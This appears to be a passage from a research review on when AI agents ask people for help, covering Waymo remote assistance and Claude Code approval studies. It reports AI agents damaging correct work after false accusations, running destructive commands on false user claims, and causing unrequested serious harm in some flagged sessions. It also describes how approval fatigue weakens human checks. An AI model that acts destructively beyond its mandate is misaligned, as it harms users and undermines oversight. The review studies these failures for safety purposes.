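DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that an error was four times as bad as a question, and let them reason at length before deciding. The share of correct decisions about when to ask rose from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. After training on worked examples of how to calculate whether to ask, Qwen made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But it had learned to calculate from an accuracy figure that the researchers supplied. When they withheld the figure, the model made one up, and its score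 fell to about 84%.

Training can also improve the questions themselves. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their method rewards a model for asking at the right times and for asking questions whose answers make the correct result more likely. In the HiL-Bench study, Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for finding more of the missing facts. After training, the model found more of these facts and asked fewer useless questions. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

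For irreversible steps, designers can leave part of the decision to software outside the model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of an error. A software gate blocked deletions and similar commands until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate reduced harmful corrections by about 72%, although many agents still accepted the false accusation. Such a gate doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but someone has to list the commands it should block.

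### Where the proofs' assumptions fail

Most of the proofs involve one mentor who answers every query with a safe action. In these experiments, the agent has to work out what to ask as well as when. In Ask2Decide, a question about a twin uses up some of the mentor's 15 messages and leaves the risk unchanged. An agent could therefore ask often enough to satisfy a theorem without ever asking about the fact that affects the risk.

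The mentor's policy may not be fixed or correct either. Pochampally's three students all agreed on only 79 of 156 scenarios, so an agent that learned from one student could break another's rules. Users can also be wrong about the facts. Zhao and colleagues had users ask for the deletion of a folder that, according to the records, contained one file. In some runs, the users also said the folder was empty. Among the 27 earlier models that acted reliably when this claim was true, the false claim reduced deletions and similar actions from 67% to 28% of runs, apparently because it prompted the models to check. But a false claim that only one record matched a name raised the rate from 65% to 78% among 18 models.

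The proofs by Plaut and colleagues also assume the agent observes everything the mentor's action depends on, which it can't do when a search tool hides the second Sophia Silva.

Finally, those proofs cover a run of T steps, and the agent is more cautious when T is larger. None of these language-model agents adjusts its caution to the number of tasks ahead of it. A benchmark task ends after a few steps, but the same model may carry out millions of tasks for different users, who may also share one expert's attention. Over that many tasks, even a tiny fixed risk per task makes an irreparable error almost certain, and the error rates in these experiments were often far above 1%.

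## Records of deployed systems that call on people

Driverless cars and coding agents already ask people for help in ordinary use. Their records show real workloads and delays, which most proofs and experiments leave out. But companies decide how much to publish, and a log cannot show what would have happened if the system had not asked.

### Who drives when a car asks for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their driverless vehicles use remote help. Waymo's reply (2026) describes a pool of mentors, whom the robotaxi company calls remote assistance agents. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an available mentor certified for that type of question. The car may ask even when it could confidently proceed alone. The mentor gives a fact or suggests a path, then returns to the pool. Mentors do not watch the cars between questions.

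A Waymo car continues to drive itself while it waits for advice, and it can reject the advice. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. In the proofs, by contrast, when the agent asks for help it always takes the mentor's action or lets the mentor act.

Most of the other companies describe similar arrangements. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

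### The figure that companies withhold

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo did disclose that it has about 70 mentors on duty at any time. They cover more than 3,000 cars, which together drive over 4 million miles a week. That works out to about one mentor for every 43 cars, and one hour of a mentor's time for every 340 miles driven.

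These numbers are little help in estimating the query rate. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 mentors could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every three miles the fleet drives, but the true rate could be far lower. Waymo adds only that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, that requests per mile have fallen, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

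In its letter to the companies, Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures are hard to interpret together because they may measure different things.

Markey also asked how often a person's input changed the car's plan, which would help show whether the questions matter. Waymo withheld this too, as a trade secret. The company could learn even more by having mentors later answer the questions that its cars settled alone, then comparing those answers with the cars' decisions.

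### A wrong answer about a school bus

The clearest public example of a mentor's error is in the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a mentor in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The mentor answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car then drove past it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

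The car asked about the right fact in time and was already behaving safely, but the answer made its behavior less safe. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path when it detects a cyclist there, but it has less reason to reject an answer about something it could not determine itself. Under the proofs that compare an agent with its mentor, this would not count as the agent's failure, because it followed the mentor's advice.

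### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a mentor to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights had failed by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Mentors took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

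Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car, though some news reports misread the total as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

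The waiting cars also delayed people who had nothing to do with Waymo. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three of them hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that city staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

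Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Even if none of those crossings led to a crash, we could be 95% confident only that the risk of a crash was below about 1 in 2,300 per crossing. Mentors confirmed some of the crossings, so the record doesn't show how safe the cars would have been without mentors.

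Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure".

### Why a low average did not prevent the queue

Waymo keeps its request rates secret, so we can only illustrate the problem with invented numbers. Suppose 800 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes a mentor one minute. On average, about 13 mentors are busy at a time. If the cars ask independently, a staff of 70 will practically never be overwhelmed.

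Now suppose the power fails, and each car reaches a dark junction after every six minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. Answering every request immediately would take about 114 mentors. With 70 mentors, only 70 cars can leave a junction each minute, so each car gets through one junction every 11.4 minutes and is stopped for 5.4 of those minutes. At any moment, about 380 of the 800 cars are waiting.

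Six hours of this would add only about 0.3% to the fleet's questions for the year. The query rate in the proofs is also an average over time, so it can be very low even if most questions come at the same time. Cars with the same software tend to find the same things unfamiliar, so a single event can make hundreds of them ask at once. A more accurate trigger would not necessarily prevent this, because each car may have a good reason to ask.

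The harm from waiting also depends on how many other cars are waiting. Stopping may be a safe fallback for one car at a quiet junction, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a fire engine. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so mentors might have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Wang and colleagues' model of agents that share one person gives each task its own fixed penalty for delay, so it leaves out the effect of other waiting cars.

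Waymo wrote that it had set its confirmation rules during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert. Fewer requests shorten the queues, but the cars must then make more decisions without human help. Waymo could also add staff, but its representatives at the March hearing would not say how many people it had hired for such surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED adds that from July 2026 a California law requires operators to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds. That requirement doesn't cover requests from the cars.

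### How often coding agents ask

A coding agent's mentor is usually its own user, so it competes less for help than a robotaxi does. The public records mostly cover programming and offer much less evidence about office work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this imbalance in reporting on a study by Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that Claude offered a choice of approaches in 35% of its stops, asked for diagnostic information in 21%, and asked about a vague request in 13%. At least two thirds of the stops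 therefore concerned facts or preferences rather than permission.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer questions than Anthropic did. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Across all the coding agents in the data, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against the agent's output in another 46%. The difference from Anthropic's figures is partly due to different users and tasks, since Anthropic's 16.4% applies only to the hardest work.

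We can't conclude from the many corrections that the agents should have asked more often, because the logs don't show whether a question would have prevented a correction or whether the user only knew what they wanted after seeing the result. Correcting an agent afterwards is also a reasonable way to improve code, though it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted in The Greek Courier, found that new users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar progression, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. Experienced users seem to check fewer steps in advance and watch for trouble instead. Part of the difference could arise because people who distrust the agent may stop using it before they reach 750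 sessions.

### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they read plans more carefully than requests to run a command. The high approval rate could still be reasonable, since most commands are harmless.

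*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others. Many said agents reduced their workload but were mentally demanding to supervise. The sample was not representative, and the answers describe what developers believe they do.

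Ordinary logs don't mark which approved commands were dangerous, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

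Most of the proofs treat the mentor as a fixed policy, so in them asking more often does not make the answers worse. In this experiment, people who had already answered many requests gave worse answers. An agent that asks about every harmless command can therefore be less safe when it reaches a harmful one. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be at work, but that does not as easily explain why their answers got worse within sessions.

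An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence because the flagged sessions were not typical and users might choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since the check lets its agent work longer without interruption.

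In August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The check blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Users therefore see fewer requests, and the ones they see are more likely to matter. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment doesn't show how well they would review them, because the testers had to answer every request, including the harmless ones the check would have let through.
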